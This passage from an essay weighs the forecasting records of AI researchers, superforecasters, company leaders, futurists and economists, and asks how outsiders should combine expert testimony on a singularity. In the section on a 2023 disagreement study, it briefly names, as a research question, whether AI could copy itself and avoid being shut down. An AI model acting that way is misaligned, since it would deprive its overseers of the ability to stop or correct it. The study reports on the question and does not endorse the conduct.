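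Something similar happened with METR's time horizons. In spring 2026, the panel predicted the longest horizon, at 80% reliability, that any model would reach by the end of the year. Experts said 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

Another weakness of the AGI question is that the panellists' own opinions decide the answer. An earlier question of this kind caused confusion. Panellists estimated what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid, and the Forecasting Research Institute first reported those shares as the chances of each scenario. The two can be very different. Someone who gives slow progress a 70% chance may expect nearly the whole panel to choose "slow" if it happens and hardly anyone to choose it otherwise. Comments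 under the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that a reader pointed out the error and that the institute corrected its report and the launch post. A forum post, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025) report, also objected that even the "slow" scenario described something close to AGI.

### Four benchmarks in 2021, five in 2025

Skilled forecasters had underestimated language models before the 2022 tournament. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, published professional forecasters' predictions for four AI benchmarks over the next four years. The best system then scored about 7% on MATH. The forecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that they expected so much by 2025. The best score had already passed 50% by June 2022. The forecasters were wrong mainly about language models.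 They underestimated progress on MMLU too, but slightly overestimated progress at recognising images altered to fool the system.

People who follow AI closely did better in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored 421 volunteers, most of whom had some professional or academic experience in AI. Half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were close to the results on most of the five benchmarks:

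| Benchmark | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (breaking into computer systems) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

These volunteers had some advantages over the 2022 participants. They were forecasting only a year ahead, and some answered after OpenAI had announced large gains on two of the tests. They were much less accurate about revenue. Although they expected fast progress, they predicted that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

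In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, a writer on the institute's panel, reviewed about 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He thinks anyone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done quite well. Todd had argued for early dates himself, but he also reports his own errors. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it had reached 40% by the end of 2025. His ranking matches the tournament's results on AI, but it relies heavily on measures that rose quickly. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect yet on employment or economic output.

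### Builders on their own field

The pioneers of AI made the opposite mistake. Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first reasoning programs, predicted with Allen Newell in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him.

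In the 1960s, Simon and Minsky had as much inside knowledge of AI as anyone. They had seen programs prove theorems and play games, and they assumed the rest of intelligence would take similar work.

AI Impacts' 2016 survey looked much better at first. Besides asking researchers about human-level AI, AI Impacts asked them when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened by 2023. He judged that the researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six, and almost always within their stated margins of error. They had even predicted that AI would be able to write a high-school history essay in 2023.

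In 2022, AI Impacts repeated the questions, mostly with different researchers. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came sooner than the new group expected and none came later. The group had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of coming as early as they did. Some had already happened by the time of the survey. A poker program had beaten leading professionals in 2019, but the median respondent didn't expect AI to play well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. ChatGPT reached five more about three months after the survey, though respondents had expected them to take between four and ten years.

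The 2016 group may not have known much more than the 2022 group. Alexander noticed that both gave similar time estimates: a few years for tasks that sounded easy, five to ten for harder ones, and decades for the hardest. In the six years between the surveys, the median predicted date moved three years later. Someone who always answers "seven years" will seem accurate in the first survey if the event happens seven years later.

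How accurate a prediction looks also depends on when it is graded. The 2016 group predicted that AI would prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 2066, which could hardly count as a mistake in 2023. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. If even a few of those proofs are correct and good enough for such a journal, the 2016 group was about forty years too late. Researchers surveyed in December 2024 weren't much better, predicting that AI would solve a famous problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though nobody has formally verified the proof yet. Portfolio reports that researchers have also brought their date for human-level AI forward by almost twenty years since 2016, so if the latest respondents are right, the first ones were too late by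 the same amount.

Geoffrey Hinton's best-known prediction shows how an AI builder can be right about a technology but misjudge its effect on a job. In 2016 he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. In 2025, hospitals were using AI to read some scans but were still short of radiologists. Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. As of September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades well-known predictions, counts the claim as a miss. Radiologists also talk to doctors, carry out procedures and take responsibility for diagnoses, and Hinton's expertise in neural networks gave him little insight into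 how hospitals would divide that work.

The same website had settled five predictions by then and counted only one as correct, the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Its misses include Dario Amodei's claim that AI would soon write 90% of code and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. This record makes company leaders look far worse than Todd's account does, partly because the website counts a prediction that comes true a year late the same as one that never does. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that the head of Anthropic's coding product said in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Amodei's prediction was therefore premature for the industry but only slightly so for his own company. Five predictions are also too few to establish an error rate, and these were chosen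 because they were high-profile.

Builders have also misjudged how much AI helps them in their own work. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Specialists in economics and machine learning had predicted time savings of nearly 40%.

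In February 2026, METR reported a later round in which developers from the original trial were about 18% faster with AI, though the uncertainty ranged from 38% faster to 9% slower. New recruits were about 4% faster. METR thought these figures were probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks where they thought it would help most. The first result is therefore out of date as a measure of what AI can do, but it is still good evidence that skilled people can use a tool for months without noticing whether it saves them time. This is a reason to prefer a company's measurements to its engineers' impressions.

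### Futurists and their graders

Ray Kurzweil has a long written record of predictions, and he has rated their accuracy higher than others have. In 2010, he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, who also co-wrote the study of ninety-five AI predictions, had volunteers assess the predictions for 2009, and they judged only about half of them right. When he repeated the exercise with the book's predictions for 2019, the volunteers judged more than half to be outright false.

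The gap between 86% and half comes largely from vague wording. If Kurzweil writes that a device is common, he can count it as a hit once the device is on sale, while a stricter grader looks for it in most homes. A grader can also count a prediction as a success even if everyone in the industry expected it. Some of his predictions were clear enough to test, and extending a trend worked best when he was predicting the same thing he had measured. In 1990, he extended the trend in chess programs and expected a computer to beat the world champion by the end of the century, which happened in 1997. He also wrote that by 2009 people would produce most of their text by dictating to a computer, which didn't happen.

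*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is easier to grade because it contains many numbers. It describes AI taking over its own development during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that most of the qualitative predictions for the first year were on schedule and that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, twelve months of progress in the scenario would take about eighteen months. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the figure to about 75%, which would shorten the eighteen months to sixteen.

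Both men helped write the scenario, so they were grading their own work, but they reported that their forecast had been too fast. The result also depends on the averaging method. When they weighted every prediction equally instead of grouping them by subject, the mean pace was already 75% in February. Outside accounts broadly agree. Observer found that AI agents had made enormous progress in coding and research, as the scenario described, but had done poorly as consumer products. Todd counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts of the period, and notes that even it was too cautious about revenue. It predicted that the leading company would make $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was making about $65 billion. Nobody can yet grade the part that matters most for the singularity, because it is set in 2027 and later.

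### A philosopher's mixed record

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked AI research from 1965 onwards, had no credentials in computing or brain science. He mainly argued that people don't handle everyday situations by following rules, so programmers could never write common sense down as a list of facts and instructions. He was largely right. Decades of attempts produced programs that failed as soon as something happened that their programmers hadn't foreseen. Dreyfus predicted what AI would achieve in the following twenty years much better than Simon or Minsky did.

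Dreyfus was less successful at predicting what machines could never do. In 1965, he made fun of how badly programs played chess, and two years later a program beat him. As he said in his defence, he had only described the programs of the time. But he also argued that masters see which part of the board matters before they calculate moves, and he doubted that programs could match them by calculation alone. IBM's Deep Blue later beat the world champion mostly by calculation. Dreyfus was more sympathetic to neural networks, but in 1992 he still thought that a network would need something like a human body and human needs to make the connections people make. Language models have neither, yet they handle much of the everyday common sense that he thought would be too hard for such systems.

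Dreyfus found a real fault in one method and sometimes treated it as a limit on all machines. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus may have made a similar error more recently. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". The following year's results favour Schmidt, according to Todd, although experts still have to check many of the proofs.

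Neither the 2022 tournament nor the institute's panel scored neuroscientists as a group, so their accuracy can't be compared with that of other groups. Individual predictions, such as Henry Markram's that a brain could be built in ten years or Myers's correct one about proteins, were mostly about biology rather than AI. The 2024 survey on copying brains may eventually help measure their accuracy, but its earliest predicted date is about nine years away.

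| Group | Main evidence | Usual error on AI | Reliability of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers and specialists | 2022 tournament, expert panel, milestone surveys | Too fast in the 1950s and 1960s, too slow since 2022 | Fair for the next few years, though few specialists took part in the tournament |
| AI company leaders | Reviews of selected public statements | Too fast, often by months | Weak, because the statements seldom include probabilities |
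| Superforecasters | 2022 tournament, expert panel | Too slow, by more than specialists in 2022 | Fair for the next few years, based on only a few AI questions |
| Volunteers who follow AI | 2025 survey | Close on most tests, too low on revenue | Fair, but covers one year and a self-selected group |
| Simple trend rules | 2022 tournament | Not reported for AI alone | Good on average over mixed questions, unproven over decades |
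| Futurists | Gradings of Kurzweil and *AI 2027* | Too fast | Weak for Kurzweil, better for *AI 2027* because it gave numbers |
| Outside critics | Individual cases such as Dreyfus | Too sure of what machines can't do | Weak |
| Neuroscientists | Individual predictions | Unknown | Too little to judge |

### Why famous predictions prove little

If 1,000 people each pick a year at random from the next fifty for an event that does happen in that time, about twenty will name the right year. If newspapers interview those twenty, readers will think the twenty understood something the other 980 missed. Famous failures are selected in a similar way. People remember Simon's and Minsky's predictions because they were so bold and so wrong, while cautious colleagues who named no date made no prediction that could be proved wrong.

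One person can also make both right and wrong predictions. Hinton worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field thought they were a dead end, and he turned out to be right, but his prediction about radiologists was wrong. People can cite either example depending on whether they want to trust him, and neither shows how often his predictions are right.

Even scored predictions can be weaker evidence than they seem. Language models improved faster than most people expected from 2022 to 2026, so someone who always expected fast progress would have done well on MATH, FrontierMath and METR's time horizons without understanding any of them especially well. In the 1960s, the same person would have been wrong about almost everything. A group has to predict well through both fast and slow periods to show judgement and not just a habit of expecting fast or slow progress, and no group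 has yet been scored through both.

### From next year's scores to the singularity

The tournament's organisers had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range forecasts to believe, but so far this hasn't worked. Participants' accuracy on the 38 scored questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The 2025 survey found much the same for forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive. People who expected it by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference could easily be chance.

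The people with early dates also predicted higher scores, but forecasters can agree about scores and still disagree about what they mean, as Clark and LeCun might. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Much of their disagreement is about whether doing well on benchmarks brings AI close to doing people's jobs.

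For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023 to look for events before 2030 that would bring their views closer together. The worried group began with a median 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics with 0.1%. One of the best questions they found was whether independent testers would conclude that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer could be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic.

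Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields of thought. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly and put little trust in long chains of theoretical argument, and a few years of test scores are unlikely to change either attitude.

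Superforecasters now have competition from AI even on short-range questions, where they have proved their skill. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI system won a seasonal Metaculus tournament for the first time, and that an analysis by the institute two months earlier suggested AI had drawn level with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* puts superforecasters ahead on a test of this kind. Good Judgment manages the superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer, but it fairly points out that most of the questions with known answers had very short deadlines.

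Short-range results can still be evidence against a distant date if the date depends on them. Suppose an expert expects AGI in 2050 because they think AI will need until 2030 to solve a third of a set of hard programming problems. If AI solves that many within weeks, they should bring the date forward or find another reason for it. An expert who gave the same date because they expect companies to reorganise slowly has much less reason to change it. The panel asks its members to explain their forecasts, so the institute can check which kind of reason each gave.

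## The case for weighing testimony question by question

Two people can give the same date for human-level AI for entirely different reasons. A reader who knows those reasons can ask who would know whether each one is true, without trusting any profession with the whole forecast. Karnofsky defended this approach in 2021, when he wrote that no obvious job or credential makes someone an expert on when transformative AI will arrive. He compared AI researchers to energy companies, which know some of what a climate forecaster needs but whose skill is in producing energy.

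Karnofsky wasn't sure that universities could supply the missing experts either. He thought forecasting transformative AI was more like modelling an election than doing political science, and more like trading in financial markets than doing academic economics. This comparison makes AI forecasting sound easier than it is, because election modellers and traders get regular feedback, while people forecasting the date of human-level AI get none.

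He had some sympathy for readers who would rather wait for hundreds or thousands of specialists to criticise one another's work and reach a consensus like the one on climate change. But he replied that a consensus could come too late to be useful, that a claim attracts its best critics only once many people take it seriously, and that anyone who always waits for a consensus will be late to every important idea that starts without one. These are good reasons to investigate the forecast, and perhaps to prepare for it, but they don't make it more likely to be true.

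Fisher and Severini reach a similar position by studying the history of the debate. In their view, people who expect AI to transform society and people who doubt it disagree mainly about three questions that science can't settle:

- whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and how anyone would recognise it
- how far ahead it makes sense to predict technology
- whether innovation will speed up, continue steadily or stall

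They accept that the public has good reason to defer to specialists on technical matters, such as how much further current systems can scale. On other questions, they want philosophers, political theorists and historically minded scholars to count as experts too. They also blame universities for ignoring these questions and leaving them to the technology industry.

The long dispute between Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, supports weighing testimony question by question. Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off. Both men have fitted many curves, so more skill at fitting them wouldn't settle the matter. Modis's method has also produced a forecast that was too low. In 2005 he expected internet use to level off at around 72% of people, but Fisher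 and Severini put the US figure at about 92%.

But Fisher and Severini go too far when they treat the pace of innovation as a question science cannot answer. Economists can measure whether research is getting easier or harder, and they have begun to do so for AI.

### Matching questions to fields

Karnofsky listed the questions behind his own forecast and named the fields that could help with each. He assigned the comparison of AI models with brains to AI research and neuroscience, the chance of explosive economic growth to growth economics and economic history, and past hype about AI to history. Comparing AI with animals called for ethology, the study of animal behaviour. The five questions inside a singularity forecast can be divided up in the same way:

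| Question | Fields that bear on it | What they leave to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Can machines match human intelligence at all? | Computer science, philosophy of mind, neuroscience | Which abilities count as intelligence |
| By what route? | AI research, neuroscience, robotics | Whether a necessary idea is still missing |
| When? | Forecasting, AI research, the economics of computing | How long present trends will last |
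| Will self-improvement compound? | Economics of innovation, AI research | How much better AI will add to research |
| What happens to society? | Economics, history, political science | How governments and companies will respond |

No profession has sole authority on any question, and a specialist may have authority on only part of a question. The philosopher John Searle argued that genuine understanding depends on biology. His argument, like Koch's doubts about conscious machines, matters for mind uploading but not for whether machines can do people's work.

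The division into questions also shows that economists should be among the witnesses. People who argue about the singularity usually ask whether to believe neuroscientists, AI builders or futurists, and leave out economists, who have studied for decades how research leads to growth. That relationship is central to the last two questions.

### What economists can add

Herbert Simon, a leading economist as well as a pioneer of AI, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In the same book he predicted that computers would bring a continuing but "not greatly accelerated" rise in productivity. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, argues that these beliefs are inconsistent. If computers could do everything people do, productivity would probably accelerate a great deal.

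Nordhaus, who won a Nobel prize in economics, defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. Rapid progress in computing isn't enough to bring this about, because people can't eat electronic output and producers also need labour, energy and materials. The outcome depends on how easily information can replace these other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, producers use so much more information as it gets cheaper that it takes a growing share of their costs, and economic growth speeds up. If it is below 1, information's share shrinks, and further progress in computing eventually makes no difference to the economy. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, the elasticity is 1.25, information capital (computers, software and the like) improves by 10% a year, and the labour force stays constant. Growth becomes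 extremely fast after about 70 years.

He tested whether the US economy was on this path by looking for six signs of it. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was too close to 1 to tell. Productivity growth had slowed since 1970 instead of rising, and the stock of capital had not grown faster than output. He also could not find hidden productivity gains in industries outside information technology. The two weakly positive signs were that capital was taking a growing share of national income and that information capital was becoming a larger part of all capital. In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches 80%. At the rate of increase since 2000, just under half a percentage point a year, the US would reach that share around 2100. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

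That was a fair reading of data that ended around 2015, and newer figures haven't clearly overturned it. Fortune (2026) reported an estimate by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson that US productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average rate of the previous decade. In *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, the Washington think tank CSIS compares the rise to the one after the 2009 financial crisis, when productivity went up because employers cut labour faster than output fell. In the late 1990s, by contrast, output itself accelerated. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now follows Nordhaus's six indicators in *Tracking the economic singularity*, but warns that even readings consistent with a takeoff wouldn't prove that one was coming.

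Economists disagree less about the theory than Nordhaus's conclusion might suggest. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a broad range of economic models predict explosive growth if AI lets capital replace labour. Nordhaus's model gives the same result when substitution is easy enough. He doubted that AI would soon do everything people do, including examining patients by hand and reading bedtime stories to children. But AI researchers and roboticists are better placed than economists to judge how soon machines will be able to do such things.

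Nordhaus's tests also look for change across the whole economy, so they could easily miss an intelligence explosion that began inside a few AI companies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, addressed that possibility directly. They asked when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more researchers or computing power. I. J. Good had written that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause an explosion. Cunningham and colleagues show that they might not, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In their model, the answer depends on three numbers:

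1. how much a given increase in research effort improves AI algorithms
2. how much a more capable AI adds to research effort
3. how much better algorithms raise the AI's capability

If the three multiply to more than 1, progress accelerates by itself. Cunningham and colleagues set the first at 1, because algorithms and research effort had both been growing about threefold a year. They set the third at 6.5, based on how much computing power raises scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. For progress to accelerate, the second must therefore be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must add more than about 15% to research effort.

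To see how the loop works, suppose someone makes the algorithms 10% more efficient. The next model scores about 0.65 points higher. Each point adds 15% to research effort, so this gain adds about 10%, which makes the algorithms another 10% more efficient, and so on.

The real rate seems to be lower. Over about 16 points of progress, Anthropic's engineers went from little proven benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. That is about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high. Even at 9%, each improvement would lead to only about 0.6 of another, well short of the one-for-one rate an explosion requires.

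But small changes can reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a later estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold is enough on its own to lower the threshold to about 7% a point, so 9% would be enough. The average may also hide a recent rise, which they think has probably occurred. If, for example, AI's benefit doubled over the last five points, each of those points was worth about 15%. In a note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors called their estimates "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

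Someone who wants to know whether AI self-improvement will compound needs both economists and AI builders. Economists have worked out which numbers matter, but only AI companies can supply some of them, such as how much of their research budgets they spend on running AI models. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this and listed it among the figures they would like companies to publish.

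Their model also separates the last two of the five questions. AI might become much better at improving algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without improving as fast at most other work. Self-improvement would then compound for a time while economic growth hardly changed. Slow economic growth is therefore weak evidence against an intelligence explosion, and even if AI research did explode, that would be only weak evidence that society was about to transform.

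### Can outsiders judge the arguments?

Most readers can't check an economist's elasticities or a neuroscientist's account of synapses, so dividing the forecast into five questions may just leave them with five groups of experts they can't judge. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* describes two broad ways to choose between experts who disagree, which are to assess the issue or to assess the experts. Assessing the issue looks unpromising because experts' training gives them a large advantage.

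In Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman took up the second and identified five sources of evidence that a novice can use:

1. the arguments that the rival experts offer for their own views and against each other's
2. agreement from other experts
3. assessments of the experts by people able to judge expertise, including through credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
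5. their track records

Interests and track records help only a little with singularity forecasts, because most groups have some interest in the answer and the best track records cover forecasts of about a year. Credentials work well when they match the question, as they did when neuroscientists reviewed Carlsmith's estimate, but nobody awards them for the forecast as a whole. Karnofsky also relied on a study of explosive growth, which economists reviewed. He reports that some reviewers disagreed strongly but that none identified a claim that clearly contradicted a consensus in their field. Karnofsky helped run the organisation that produced most of these studies and arranged the reviews, so an outsider might prefer reviewers chosen by someone else.

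Goldman pointed out that arguments can help even a novice who can't judge an expert's premises, because the novice can still notice which expert answers objections and which ignores them. In 2010, readers who knew no biology could see that Kurzweil had given no measure of how fast scientists were coming to understand the brain. But this kind of evidence favours good debaters, and readers still had to trust a biologist on whether Myers's protein example was sound.

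In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) discusses experts who confidently judge questions outside their own field, such as Linus Pauling, a great chemist who promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer. Such experts often lack the other field's evidence or the skill to interpret it, and their success in their own field may keep them from noticing. Ballantyne recommends that they be more modest and work with specialists from the other field.

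His warning applies to Hinton's prediction about radiologists, and to a neuroscientist who uses the complexity of neurons to predict when machines that may not resemble brains will arrive. But it can't serve as a rule for excluding witnesses. Almost everyone is a trespasser on questions that need evidence from several fields, as Ballantyne recognised, and a strict ban would leave almost nobody to answer them. A better use of the warning is to ask what evidence shows that an expert's skill still applies when they move to a new question.

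Eliezer Yudkowsky was more optimistic about outsiders. In a 2007 essay, *Argument Screens Off Authority*, he imagined a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks without explaining it. A listener can reasonably believe the geologist, because geologists usually have good grounds for what they say about rocks. But once the listener fully understands the grounds for a claim, the speaker's reputation adds little, since it was only a sign that good grounds probably existed. Yudkowsky allowed that authority seldom becomes completely irrelevant, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence the listener hasn't heard.

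This exception matters a great deal here because Yudkowsky's principle works for some steps in an argument and fails for others. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that 1 divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, and it doesn't matter that Cunningham is an economist. But the same reader can't tell whether the engineers were right about their own productivity, or whether the model leaves out something important. Outsiders can check the logic and arithmetic themselves and defer only on the premises they can't check. This takes effort, but much less than becoming an expert in five fields.

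### Why 1,580 answers may be worth five

Goldman's remaining source of evidence, agreement from other experts, is harder to use than it looks. He rejected the idea that a novice should simply "go by the numbers". If a guru's followers believe whatever he tells them, a thousand followers provide no more evidence than he does alone. Similarly, the average answer from a survey of 1,580 AI researchers may not be much more reliable than one person's opinion if most of them took their views from the same source.

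In *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that counting heads is often a bad idea but denies that opinions must be independent to carry weight. Some cases support him. If a hundred researchers studied the arguments of Clark and LeCun and ninety sided with Clark, that would give an outsider some evidence, even if none of the researchers had an original thought on the matter. Dependence reduces the value of extra opinions but doesn't always eliminate it.

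Statistics offers a way to estimate the reduction. When people's errors are independent, they tend to cancel, and the average of n estimates has a variance (expected squared error) 1/n as large as a single estimate's. Errors that people share don't cancel. If all the errors are equally large and every pair has the same correlation r, then n respondents are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. With 1,580 respondents and a correlation of 0.2, this is 1,580 / 316.8, or about 5. Asking more people hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r. If all 19,874 people invited to the latest AI Impacts survey had replied, they would still have been worth about 5. Their answers could have removed any distortion caused by non-response, but they would have added almost no independent judgement. With a correlation of 0.05, the 1,580 would be worth about 20.

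The correlation of 0.2 is invented. Nobody can measure the real one before AI arrives, because researchers who agree may all be right or may share a mistake. But there is good evidence that they share mistakes. The survey's choice between "tasks" and "occupations" moved the even-chance date by 69 years, which could not have happened if each respondent's error were independent of the wording. Researchers also read the same papers and use the same new models. Fisher and Severini suspect that the idea of a singularity had already influenced many of the people in the expert surveys that Bostrom used. If so, the surveys could not serve as an independent check on it.

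The survey still has some value, since five independent experts are worth listening to. But an estimate would be more reliable if it drew on people whose errors have different causes. An economist who starts from the rate at which research becomes harder may be just as wrong as an AI researcher who starts from recent benchmarks, but they are less likely to be wrong for the same reason. This advantage shrinks if both take their figures from the same METR report.

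### Who chooses the weights

A common way to combine estimates from several groups is to average their log-odds. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The forecaster takes the logarithm of each group's odds, averages the results and converts the average back into a probability. This method gives more influence to estimates close to 0% or 100% than a simple average does.

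Suppose that neuroscientists give human-level AI a 10% chance by some date, superforecasters 40% and AI builders 60%. All three figures are invented.

| Weight on neuroscientists | Weight on superforecasters | Weight on AI builders | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 32% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 24% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 60% |

Every row uses the same estimates with different weights. Someone who says that only AI builders should decide gives them a weight of 1 and everyone else 0, while someone who prefers neuroscientists will choose different weights. The formula can't show who is right, so choosing the weights still requires deciding whom to believe. Equal weights aren't neutral either, because they depend on how one divides people into groups. If university researchers and company staff counted as separate groups and both said 60%, the equal-weight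 estimate would rise from 32% to about 39%.

Karnofsky faced the same difficulty. One of his sources put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 20%, based only on how long people had been trying to build AI, how much they had invested and their lack of success so far. The model based on the brain's computing power gave about 80%, and a survey of AI researchers about 70%. He settled on roughly two thirds without saying how much weight he had given each source, so a critic who agreed with every source could still reject his conclusion.

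Weights are still needed when the five questions are taken separately, but they are easier to defend. There is one reason to give neuroscientists most of the weight on how soon anyone will copy a brain, and another to give economists a good deal of weight on whether research effort meets diminishing returns. The reader in the earlier example thinks AI probably doesn't require an understanding of the brain and gives human-level AI a 33% chance by a certain date. If that reader also sees a 30% chance that self-improvement would compound once human-level AI arrived, the chance of human-level AI by that date followed by an intelligence explosion is about 10%.

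The final figure hardly changes if neuroscientists show that the brain route can't succeed in time, but it doubles to about 20% if economists and AI builders persuade the reader that compounding is twice as likely as the reader had thought. On these numbers, the disagreement over self-improvement deserves far more attention than the disagreement over neurons, the subject of many of the best-known attacks on Kurzweil.

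Dividing a forecast can also mislead, because anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps. If ten steps each have an 80% chance, multiplying them gives about 11%, but the true chance could be far higher if the steps tend to succeed or fail together. The reader therefore has to estimate each step on the assumption that the earlier ones have already happened. For example, a world that has just built human-level AI would probably have better AI research tools than today's, so a specialist who thinks compounding is unlikely with present systems should say whether it would still be unlikely then.
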